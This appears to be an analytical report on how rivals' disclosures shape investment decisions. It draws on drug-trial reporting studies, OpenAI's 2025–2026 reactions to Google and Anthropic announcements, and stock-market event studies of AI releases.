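A small change in reporting can make a company wait. Suppose a project costs 2, pays 10 if it succeeds and has a 30% chance of success, so starting now is worth 10 × 0.3 − 2 = 1. A rival is already testing a similar drug, also with a 30% chance of success. If the rival succeeds, the company's own chance rises to 65%. If the rival fails, it falls to 15% and the project is no longer worth starting. Knowing the rival's result would therefore raise the project's expected value to 0.3 × (6.5 − 2) = 1.35. A payoff next period is worth only 80%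 as much as one today, so waiting for that result is worth 1.08, slightly more than starting now.

The decision then depends on the chance that the rival publishes. The share of all Phase 2 trials with results published within two years rose from 68% before the rule to 78% after it. Waiting is worth 0.99 at 68%, so the company starts now, but 1.02 at 78%, so it holds back. The other numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the model Cunningham and colleagues use. In the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues, by contrast, firms that expect rivals to publish failures invest sooner, because the first to invest takes all the revenue. The drug evidence suggests that being first matters less in this industry than Bobtcheff and colleagues assume.

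Trials may have slowed for many reasons, so the before-and-after comparison alone can't show that companies were waiting. Better evidence is that, after 2017, companies progressed more slowly when many trials of drugs with the same mechanism had finished but not yet reported results. When the number of these pending results was 2.7 times as high, a company's chance of completing its own trial in a given month was about 0.5 percentage points lower (the average was 1.8%). Before 2017, pending results made no clear difference. Universities and other non-industry sponsors also published far more after the rule, but their trials slowed much less, if at all.

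The rule probably caused some of the 200-day increase, but the evidence doesn't show how much. The slowdown began in 2015 and 2016, after the government had announced the rule but before it took effect. Companies may have been preparing for it, or trials may have been getting slower anyway. Costs may also have risen more for companies than for universities. Mechanisms with many pending results are also crowded fields in which companies compete for patients, although the finding held when the researchers adjusted for the numbers of trials started and completed. The pandemic does not explain the general slowdown in starting and completing trials, which remained when the researchers excluded data from after March 2020.

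Krieger had assumed that companies do not delay trials to learn from rivals, because their patents keep running while they wait. The two findings are compatible because Krieger's data end in 2014, and waiting may have become worthwhile only once companies could count on seeing their rivals' results.

### What companies keep to themselves

A rival's success can also change what a company discloses. In *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, Kao (2025) found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a company 13% less likely to report the results of its own trials. The study compared changes in reporting at companies that faced a new approval with changes at those that did not. One explanation is that a company that has fallen behind may not want to reveal how good its drug is. Another is that it loses interest in the project and does not write up the results.

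Selective reporting makes an industry look more successful than it is. Suppose 30% of Phase 2 trials succeed. Successes would make up 38% of the published results at the reporting rates from before 2017, and 34% at the rates after the rule. A company that estimated its odds from the earlier published results would have been too optimistic about starting a similar project.

### What carries over to language model agents

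The leading AI developers resemble drug companies that treat the same disease through the same mechanism. Most of them build agents by applying reinforcement learning to large language models, and they sell those agents to similar customers, so each developer should learn a lot about its own projects from rivals' results. If one company abandoned a training method and the others learned why, Krieger's findings suggest that some would drop it too, even though they had gained an advantage over that company.

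Agent developers probably try harder than drug companies to catch up when they learn of a rival's success. A drug company often cannot copy a rival's drug, because patents protect it and regulators usually give an approved drug at least five years of exclusive rights. AI developers rely much more on secrecy, so a rival that works out how an agent was trained can generally use the method. Zhang's finding that strong rivals deter investment may therefore apply less to agents, since a company that can still catch up by imitation has less reason to give up.

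Waiting for a rival's results is the response least likely to carry over from drug development to AI agents. A Phase 2 trial takes about two years, and its sponsor must publish the result by a legal deadline, so a rival drug company knows roughly when it will learn the result. Agent developers often test ideas in days or weeks, and the best agents keep improving while a developer waits. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best agents' horizon grows about 3.5-fold in 200 days. Few developers would wait that long to save the cost of an ordinary experiment. Developers might accept a shorter delay before an extremely expensive training run if they expected a rival to reveal soon whether the approach worked.

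Estimates of the cost of bringing a drug to market range from just over $100 million to more than $1 billion, and every drug needs its own trials. Companies therefore respond to news with large, visible decisions to start or stop developing a drug. Training a leading AI model is also expensive, but a company that already has one can try a new scaffold with a few engineers. Its reactions are likely to be smaller, faster and more frequent than those in the drug studies, and outsiders would seldom see them.

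The two industries also disclose different things. Much of the drug evidence concerns failures, which companies must now publish by law, whereas AI companies mostly announce successes and rarely describe failed training runs. A failed drug trial can also discredit a whole approach, while a weak result for an agent often reveals a fault that the next model may fix. Bad news is therefore likely to discourage investment less for agents than for drugs.

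We can learn almost nothing from drug studies about whether disclosure makes rivals less careful. A drug company cannot respond to a competitor's progress by skipping Phase 3, because regulators would refuse to approve the drug. AI developers have much more freedom to shorten safety testing. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had that freedom and often used it after seeing an opponent do the same, but the experiment had no comparison group that played without seeing the opponent's progress.

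## How AI companies have reacted to rivals' disclosures

AI companies rarely explain why they move staff or computing power between projects. But leaked memos and executives' remarks show what OpenAI did on four occasions between December 2025 and September 2026, soon after it learned of a rival's progress. The rival was Google the first time and Anthropic the other three.

### The "code red" of December 2025

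In November 2025, Google released its Gemini 3 model and put it into its search engine and other products the same day. The model scored well on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Google's Gemini chatbot had already grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

On 1 December, about two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The Wall Street Journal, which saw the memo, reported that Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal, and that OpenAI would delay advertising, an assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for health and shopping (summarised in Becker's Hospital Review, *OpenAI's 'code red' forces slowdown in health AI agents*). The Decoder added that image generation was an especially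 urgent priority because Google had released a strong image model alongside Gemini 3. News of a rival's progress therefore seems to have slowed some of OpenAI's work on agents.

The evidence that OpenAI moved resources is strong. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) used its own sources for the push on ChatGPT but relied on The Information, which broke the story, for the delay to agents. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, then told reporters that the company had put more resources into ChatGPT (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Altman later described the code red on a podcast as a quick reaction to a possible competitive threat (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*). He also mentioned an earlier code red that year over DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

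OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, but it can't have built the model in response. Simo said the work had taken many months, and outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks. At most, the code red changed the launch date. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, which reposted a report from The Verge, said OpenAI had first planned to launch later in December. If so, OpenAI brought the release forward by less than three weeks. Simo said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing.

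Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that she also denied OpenAI had rushed the model. OpenAI was facing lawsuits and criticism for releasing models too quickly, so its executives had good reason to play down any link to Google. Neither Kahn nor Axios reported how long OpenAI spent on safety testing, which would be better evidence of whether it became less careful.

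OpenAI meant the shift to be temporary. Fortune (2025) reported that the code red would last eight weeks, longer than the company's earlier ones because of the holidays. Advertising came back sooner. Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that OpenAI announced its first ad tests on 16 January, 46 days after the memo. The code red may not have affected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at all. When a reporter asked the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, whether it had changed how his team worked, he dismissed the idea and said the team had always turned down most other projects.

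Gemini 3's abilities were only one of OpenAI's worries. Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that ChatGPT's user growth was slowing and that the company was counting on raising another $100 billion. Altman's priorities included faster and more reliable answers, which help to keep users but do little for scores on difficult tests. This suggests that he feared losing customers more than losing a technical lead. He acted before he knew whether customers would leave, and ten days later he said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*.

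OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave a more routine explanation. He called a code red a common way to focus a company that was "doing a bazillion things" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*). By his account, OpenAI had taken on too many projects and would have had to cut some eventually, and Gemini 3 affected which projects it cut and when.

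Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. According to The Decoder, this led to a restructuring that eventually produced Gemini.

### The turn to coding and business tools in March 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic was winning business customers with Claude Code, an agent that writes software, and Cowork, an agent that operates office programs. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, reported that Anthropic's share of the AI chatbot invoices tracked by Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, had risen from just over 10% to more than 60% in a year, while OpenAI's had fallen from almost 90% to about 35%. Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from current sales, had reached $19 billion, including $6 billion added in February.

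In March, Simo told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call". OpenAI would concentrate on coding and business customers, and Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, would choose which projects to cut. Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, quoted her as saying, "We are very much acting as if it's a code red." Soon afterwards OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, and stop handling purchases inside ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*.

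It's hard to say how quickly OpenAI reacted, because Anthropic's rise took a year and OpenAI had already started to respond. In December, Lightcap said the company was pushing to sell to businesses but lacked certain products for them, such as coding assistants that could draw on a firm's own code. In February, OpenAI released an improved coding model (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026), and by early March Codex's weekly users had more than tripled to 1.6 million. Simo's speech therefore strengthened an existing push, though the decision to give up other products for it was newer.

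OpenAI seems to have worried more about losing customers to Anthropic than about Anthropic's technical ability. In December, it published scores on GDPval, its own test of professional work in fields such as law and finance. GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts on 70.9% of tasks, compared with 59.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Those scores alone gave OpenAI's managers little reason for alarm, but three months later, as businesses moved to Anthropic, the company was cutting products to catch up. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI designed the test and had released newer models by March, and a benchmark may miss what makes an agent useful from day to day.

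Capability still mattered indirectly, since customers had tried Anthropic's agents and liked what they could do. Anthropic's sales also showed OpenAI which kind of agent businesses would pay for, which no benchmark could show. OpenAI could already build agents. The year before, it had launched one that used a web browser, but most users left because it was unclear what the agent was for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*.

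OpenAI also had reasons of its own to close Sora. The app had reached first place in Apple's App Store but failed to hold its audience. It used a lot of scarce computing power, made no profit, and drew complaints about deepfakes and copyright that could have been awkward in a future share offering. Staff told The Wall Street Journal that managers often moved chips between teams without warning. These problems could have ended Sora even if Anthropic had never sold an agent. Anthropic's success better explains where OpenAI put its effort next than why it closed Sora.

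Established companies also reacted to OpenClaw, a free scaffold that runs an agent on whichever model the user chooses. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, built it. After it became hugely popular, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity each launched a similar system, and OpenAI hired Steinberger. Kahn describes these moves as part of a rush into agents, although Perplexity and Microsoft may have started work on their systems before OpenClaw became popular.

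### Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's cybersecurity releases

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described several of the flaws, reported test scores, and stated that Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic gave access to a group of partners and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The partners included Google, a rival that could now study the model far more closely than other rivals could.

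Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising its own cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, and said it would open its access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. On 7 May it offered a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted organisations that protect critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that this model was roughly on a par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

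OpenAI had planned much of its GPT-5.4-Cyber release months earlier, although the timing suggests a hurried answer to Anthropic. On 10 December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) promised an access programme for security specialists. OpenAI launched the programme on 5 February with $10 million in credits, and *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) invited security teams to apply for models that were more capable or refused fewer requests. GPT-5.4-Cyber was one such model, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training and fewer restrictions. OpenAI was already finishing a product two days after Anthropic's announcement, so it had almost certainly begun the work before then.

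OpenAI could still have changed the release date, the number of people it admitted and its description of the programme in response to Anthropic's announcement. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI attributed the expansion to the stronger models it expected to release in the following months, and did not mention Anthropic. But OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). That sounds like a criticism of Anthropic's short list of partners and is the best evidence that Anthropic's announcement influenced OpenAI, but it concerns who should have access rather than how much to invest.

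Work that a company was already doing can easily look like a reaction to a rival's disclosure, as happened with OpenAI's next general model, GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that Anthropic had expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to catch up. The institute published its result about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI already had GPT-5.5 on the way at the time of that announcement, so the companies had probably reached similar abilities independently.

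Nearly everything OpenAI visibly did after Anthropic's announcement was already under way before it, so OpenAI's behaviour gives little support to Ding's model, in which warnings provoke rivals. OpenAI might have brought forward a later training run, but outsiders would not have seen that.

### The Navier–Stokes effort of September 2026

The fourth episode began on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company responded by setting groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems.

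One group of nearly 100 agents soon solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids that flow without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. It put about 10,000 agents on the problem at once, and they found a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. They proved that, under these equations, a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. A second model then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check.

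OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) across all the problems. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

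Altman said publicly that OpenAI had acted after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, writing, "We were curious if ours could do it too." By his account, OpenAI took the rumour as proof that the problem could be solved.

The rumour was also partly wrong. It concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had a checked proof about the Euler equations, but only an unchecked proof of an easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI thus spent millions of dollars on a problem it believed someone had already solved, and became the first to solve it.

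OpenAI's second reason for the effort was a new internal model, which it had been training since 28 August and which was doing far better in mathematics than earlier ones. The company would have wanted difficult problems to test it on even without the rumour. Its account also suggests that it chose Navier–Stokes as the main target because of the agents' success with the Euler equations. The rumour therefore explains well why the effort began on 1 September and aimed at the prize problems, but it explains the effort's final size less well.

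Buckmaster disputes parts of this account. According to Scientific American, he says that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and, after hearing about his work, turned to "forcing", the use of an outside force to push the fluid. If he is right, OpenAI learned from the rumour where to look as well as what was possible. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its models on the drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into Codex. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work. It said that anonymised data from the pair's sessions was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The two efforts may also resemble each other because both built on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

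The leak also made Buckmaster and Alpöge hurry to publish. They had planned to spend longer turning their computer-generated proofs into readable papers, but then learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress. Their results came out about 12 hours before OpenAI's. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, which he called "AI slop".

Willison compares the episode with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. He asks whether the same is becoming true of mathematics. That probably depends on how easily a company can try. OpenAI already had the model and the chips, and the problem had an exact statement and a reliable way to check the answer. A rival that heard a rumour about a new way to train agents would have a much vaguer target.

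### How the disclosures shaped the direction of effort

| What OpenAI learned of | First visible reaction | Where effort went | What lost out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3's launch, scores and growing use | After about two weeks | ChatGPT and image generation | Advertising, Pulse, health and shopping agents |
| Sales of Claude Code and Cowork | After months of losing customers | Coding and business agents | Video and shopping |
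| The Mythos warning and test scores | Within a week, mostly as planned | Wider access to cybersecurity models | Nothing known |
| A rumour about mathematics | The same day | Navier–Stokes | The other prize problems |

In each case, OpenAI put its effort into the field where its rival had succeeded, although it was already heading there in the third. A rival's successful chatbot led OpenAI to delay some of its agents in December, while successful agents led it to cut other products in March. The DeepSeek alarm of early 2025 fits the same pattern. DeepSeek had given its model away, and Altman responded by saying that OpenAI needed a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). A disclosure about AI in general may therefore fail to increase investment in agents, or even reduce it.

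OpenAI mostly took the staff and chips for these reactions from other work. None of the four cases shows any sign that it raised its total budget because of a rival. The Navier–Stokes effort used several million dollars' worth of computing power in a few days, a small sum for a company that was hoping to raise $100 billion. These episodes can't show whether disclosure increases total investment, because a company's budget depends on investors and long contracts for chips, and a memo to staff would reveal little about either.

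Independent evaluations played almost no part in these reactions. Benchmark scores added to the alarm over Gemini 3, but OpenAI was also worried about the product itself and Google's user numbers. Sales led to the shift in March, and a leak led to the work on Navier–Stokes. The UK institute tested GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had made its first cybersecurity releases. If every outside evaluator had kept its results secret, OpenAI would probably have done much the same. This supports Christiano's view that developers learn little from published tests, though only for reactions that become public.

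### Disclosures that drew no response

These four cases can't show how often a disclosure has an effect, because reporters write about companies that react. A manager who reads about a rival's new model and changes nothing doesn't send a memo that could leak. All four cases also come from a single company, which may be more easily alarmed than its competitors or may leak more.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that did not follow its rivals. Sora was briefly the most popular app in Apple's store, and OpenAI was worried enough about Google's image models to include them among the priorities of its code red. Yet as of March 2026, Anthropic had deliberately stayed out of image, video and audio generation, according to The Decoder. It kept to coding and business customers while OpenAI and Google competed on image generation. A company with a successful speciality may have little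 reason to follow a rival into another field.

OpenAI's cybersecurity warning of December 2025 may be another example. The company reported that its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and said that it was preparing for each new model to be highly capable in cybersecurity. Like Anthropic's warning in April, this combined safety concerns with news of rapid progress, but it drew far less attention. Anthropic announced a stronger model, Mythos, four months after OpenAI's warning. It would surely have been improving its models' coding skills anyway, and it attributed Mythos's hacking ability to those skills, so the timing is not evidence that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI.

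Publicity also affects which reactions people look for. In June 2026, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that rivalled Mythos but received far less fanfare (Axios, *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). Few reporters would have thought to ask whether Anthropic or Google changed a project because of it.

Altman expected OpenAI to declare a code red, a company-wide alarm, "once, maybe twice a year". His estimate suggests that even a company known for its alarms lets most of its rivals' news pass without one. If rivals made 20 important disclosures in a year, for example, only 5% to 10% of them would set off a code red. The figure of 20 is invented, and smaller reactions, such as moving a few engineers, are probably much more common.

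Executives have reason to exaggerate a rival's threat when they want staff to accept cancelled projects, and to say that a product was planned all along when they are launching it. During the code red, Altman's memo stressed the threat from Google, while Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a response to it. Both statements could be accurate, since the memo mainly concerned ChatGPT and the model was already finished. Dated plans and test records are more reliable than such statements. For example, the February launch of OpenAI's access programme explains its April releases better than anything its staff said at the time.

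A researcher could reduce the selection problem by listing every major launch, leak and evaluation before checking what each rival did over a fixed period, such as the next eight weeks. This would include disclosures that no rival responded to, but it would still miss reactions that stayed inside a company, unless evaluators with access to internal records, as METR now has at Anthropic, were allowed to report them.

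## How investors respond to agent announcements

In its visible reactions to rivals, OpenAI mostly reassigned staff and chips it already had. A developer's total budget depends more on investors, who may offer it more or less money after a rival shows what its agents can do. Share prices are the easiest part of investors' response to measure, because they can change within minutes of the news.

### How an event study works

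An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would probably have had anyway. The difference is the abnormal return. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of Anthropic's announcements, uses the standard formula:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rm)

R is the share's actual return on a given day, and Rm is the return on a benchmark, usually the whole market. Researchers estimate α (the share's usual drift) and β (its usual sensitivity to the benchmark) from earlier trading, often about 100 days. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. A window of [−1, +1] runs from the trading day before the event to the trading day after it.

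For example, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17.0% on 27 January 2025, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.5%. If Nvidia's α was 0.1% and its β was 2, the formula gives a predicted return of 0.1% + 2 × (−1.5%) = −2.9%. The abnormal return was then −17.0% − (−2.9%) = −14.1%. These values of α and β are invented, but any plausible ones leave most of the fall unexplained. The adjustment can't remove the effect of other news about Nvidia or chips. It also removes too much if the announcement itself pulled down the whole market.

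### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Nvidia's fall followed the release of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from China. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared that release with the release of Kimi K3, which another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, announced in July 2026. Both models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download the trained model.

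| Shares or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and its reported training costs were very low. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, and shares in Broadcom, another chipmaker, fell more than 19% (Nusca, 2025).

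Kimi K3 was more like an announcement about agents. It ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects, but its price was much closer to that of the leading models. It gave customers another supplier but was not a sign that AI needed fewer chips. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that sell similar models, suffered the heaviest losses.

Taboga's figures are raw price changes, not abnormal returns. Many companies reported results during both periods, and in July investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed escalation in the US-Iran war. The differences between companies are more informative than the size of any one fall, since a general decline wouldn't explain why Zhipu AI lost 35% and Alibaba less than 1%.

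Some companies gained from DeepSeek's release. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that US firms whose business was highly exposed to generative AI earned abnormal returns 1.2% higher than firms with little exposure. The gain was larger for firms that had trouble raising money, which fits the idea that a free model made AI cheaper to adopt.

### The software sell-off of early 2026

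Anthropic's agent products set off a broader fall among companies that sell software and data. On 2 February 2026, Anthropic announced a plug-in that let its office agent, Cowork, review contracts and draft non-disclosure agreements. *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $285 billion within 24 hours. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent online, and investors feared that businesses would rent less of it if agents did the work.

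Estimates of the total loss depend heavily on the starting date. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* gave $830 billion for a week with six straight days of losses. Dubach, in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, put it at about $2 trillion and noted that a large software fund had fallen 32% since September. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the same fund fell 12% over four sessions and then partly recovered. Much of the decline therefore came before the legal plug-in. Dubach also dates Anthropic's release of 11 plug-ins to 30 January, one trading day earlier than Kahn does, and a one-day error can invalidate a short-window event study.

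During the sell-off, Anthropic also launched a model for financial analysis on 5 February, and financial services shares fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). The French advertising group Publicis dropped more than 9%, but Indyk and Masoni reported that it had just published its own results.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* examined a later episode, in which Anthropic promoted its coding agent as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. The sample contained eight companies, such as IBM, that maintain or modernise old systems, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on those systems. Seven large software and cloud companies were the benchmark. The table shows average cumulative abnormal returns around 24 February.

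| Group | [0, +1] | [−1, +1] | [−3, +3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that service old systems | −0.9% | −6.4% | −7.6% |
| Financial companies that may use them | +0.3% | −2.6% | −4.8% |

Most of the three-day fall came on 23 February, the day the television network CNBC covered the story and one day before the paper's event date. The benchmark also included Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow, which investors had been selling because of agents. The figures therefore show how much worse the service companies did than other software firms, not how much worse they did than the market. The losses at financial companies are harder to explain, because cheaper modernisation should help them. Investors in all 31 companies were reacting to the same few days of news, so the companies provide much less evidence than 31 separate events would.

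### Studies of many releases

Averaging over many releases reduces the influence of unrelated news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used 29 releases by five leading developers and 36 by others. It measured each company's exposure by how closely its share price had moved with weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. It then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

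From the day of a leading developer's release to five trading days later, the most exposed companies' shares gained 1.7% more than those of the least exposed. Based on weeks without such releases, the usual gap over six trading days was about 0.4%. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices cut the 1.7% to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The gap also began to open before the releases, perhaps because news leaked or early testers talked. The result shows that releases affect share prices but not how investors value rival AI developers, since the most exposed firms included the travel company Expedia and the least exposed included the chipmaker AMD.

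Software companies' stock returns used to beat expectations after AI news, on average, but now fall short of them. FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* describes a study by the research firm Prometeia of 13 AI events between May 2025 and February 2026. In the ten days after the news, software and IT companies' returns averaged 0.75% below expectations. In an earlier sample that began in 2022, they averaged 0.37% above expectations.

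Investors can also change their minds quickly. In late August 2026, Salesforce and Snowflake shares jumped after both companies reported growing AI revenue. On 8 September, days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Salesforce fell about 4% and ServiceNow about 5%, according to *软件股的AI焦虑又来了，Astra成了新变量* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai).

AI releases could affect every developer's borrowing costs by moving interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell mainly when forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for general AI closer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025)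 extended the sample from an earlier version of that paper to 47 models and found that yields fell around closed releases but rose by a similar amount around open-weight ones. Even if the releases caused these changes in yields, the changes would have little effect on what rivals can afford. A developer that borrows $10 billion saves only $10 million a year when its interest rate falls by 0.1 percentage points.

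### From share prices to spending

A falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise new money, though it takes no money out of the company, because investors are trading existing shares with one another. Suppose a developer has 200 million shares and wants to raise $2 billion. At $100 a share, it must issue 20 million new shares, and the buyers will own 9% of the company. After a 35% fall like Zhipu AI's, it must issue about 31 million, and the buyers will own 13%.

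Changes in share prices can also be poor predictors of spending. Investors sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected developers to buy fewer chips, but its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending that April to $82 billion a year later. Taboga argues that cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. Weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens to 58 trillion in 18 months. Closed models from four leading US developers processed almost forty times as many tokens, even though their share fell from 64% to 23%. Demand for chips was already growing before R1, so these figures don't show that its release increased spending, only that the fall in Nvidia's shares wasn't followed by a fall in investment.

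Taboga also suggests that US companies responded to Chinese competition by releasing their own open-weight models. This is plausible for OpenAI, since Altman called for a new open-source strategy after DeepSeek's success. It is less convincing for Google, which launched its open-weight Gemma models in 2024, before R1 appeared.

Developers with successful agents have themselves raised very large sums. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, up from $183 billion in its previous round, according to company announcements cited in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). The new investors received about 8% of the company for a sum that would have bought 16% at the earlier valuation. Anthropic's sales were growing rapidly, so the higher valuation can't be attributed to any one demonstration. Moonshot AI was reportedly seeking a stock market listing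 at a valuation of about $30 billion within days of releasing Kimi K3, when its annual recurring revenue was about $300 million.

Both examples concern the company that made the announcement. Evidence of a race would be extra investment in its rivals, such as start-ups building competing agents. That is hard to establish because investors and founders often negotiate for weeks or months before they announce a deal. A start-up that reports new funding a month after a famous demonstration may have agreed the terms before it. A count of deals would also include start-ups that raised money because of a general boom in AI.

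Investors can also press companies to spend less. Dubach describes an apparent paradox that Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out in early 2026: investors were selling shares in large cloud companies because spending on AI might earn too little, while also selling shares in software companies because AI might replace their products. Both fears can be right, though Dubach argues otherwise. If competition keeps the price of agents low, customers could cancel their software subscriptions while the companies that built the data centres still earn poor returns. In that case, a rival's impressive agent could make investors less willing to pay for more data centres.

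### Do investors use published evaluations?

The evidence that investors rely on time horizons is anecdotal. The Star described Wall Street investors studying METR's chart, which suggests they pay attention to it but not that it changed what they bought or funded.

The timing of the DeepSeek shock suggests that benchmark scores alone may have little effect on investors. DeepSeek published R1's scores on 20 January 2025, but chip shares fell mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the model's popularity had circulated. Investors may therefore have responded more to independent analysis than to the developer's own scores, though the app's popularity could also explain the delay.

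Björkegren compared models more systematically, using scores from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Bond yields reacted no differently to high-scoring models than to low-scoring ones. However, bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, and an investor choosing between two developers might pay much more attention to scores. METR's time horizons offer a better test when they are published well after a model's release, because an abnormal return on the publication day would more plausibly be a response to the score.

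### Why some rivals gain funding and others lose it

A disclosure can change both the chance that a rival's project will work and the profit the rival would make if it did. Suppose two start-ups each have a 20% chance of building an agent worth $5 billion, so investors value each at $1 billion. A leading developer then demonstrates a similar agent, which raises both start-ups' chances to 40%. The first start-up has long contracts with hospitals and can still expect $3 billion if it succeeds, so its value rises to $1.2 billion. The second sells a general office agent that competes directly with the leader's and can now expect only $1 billion if it succeeds, so its value falls to $0.4 billion.

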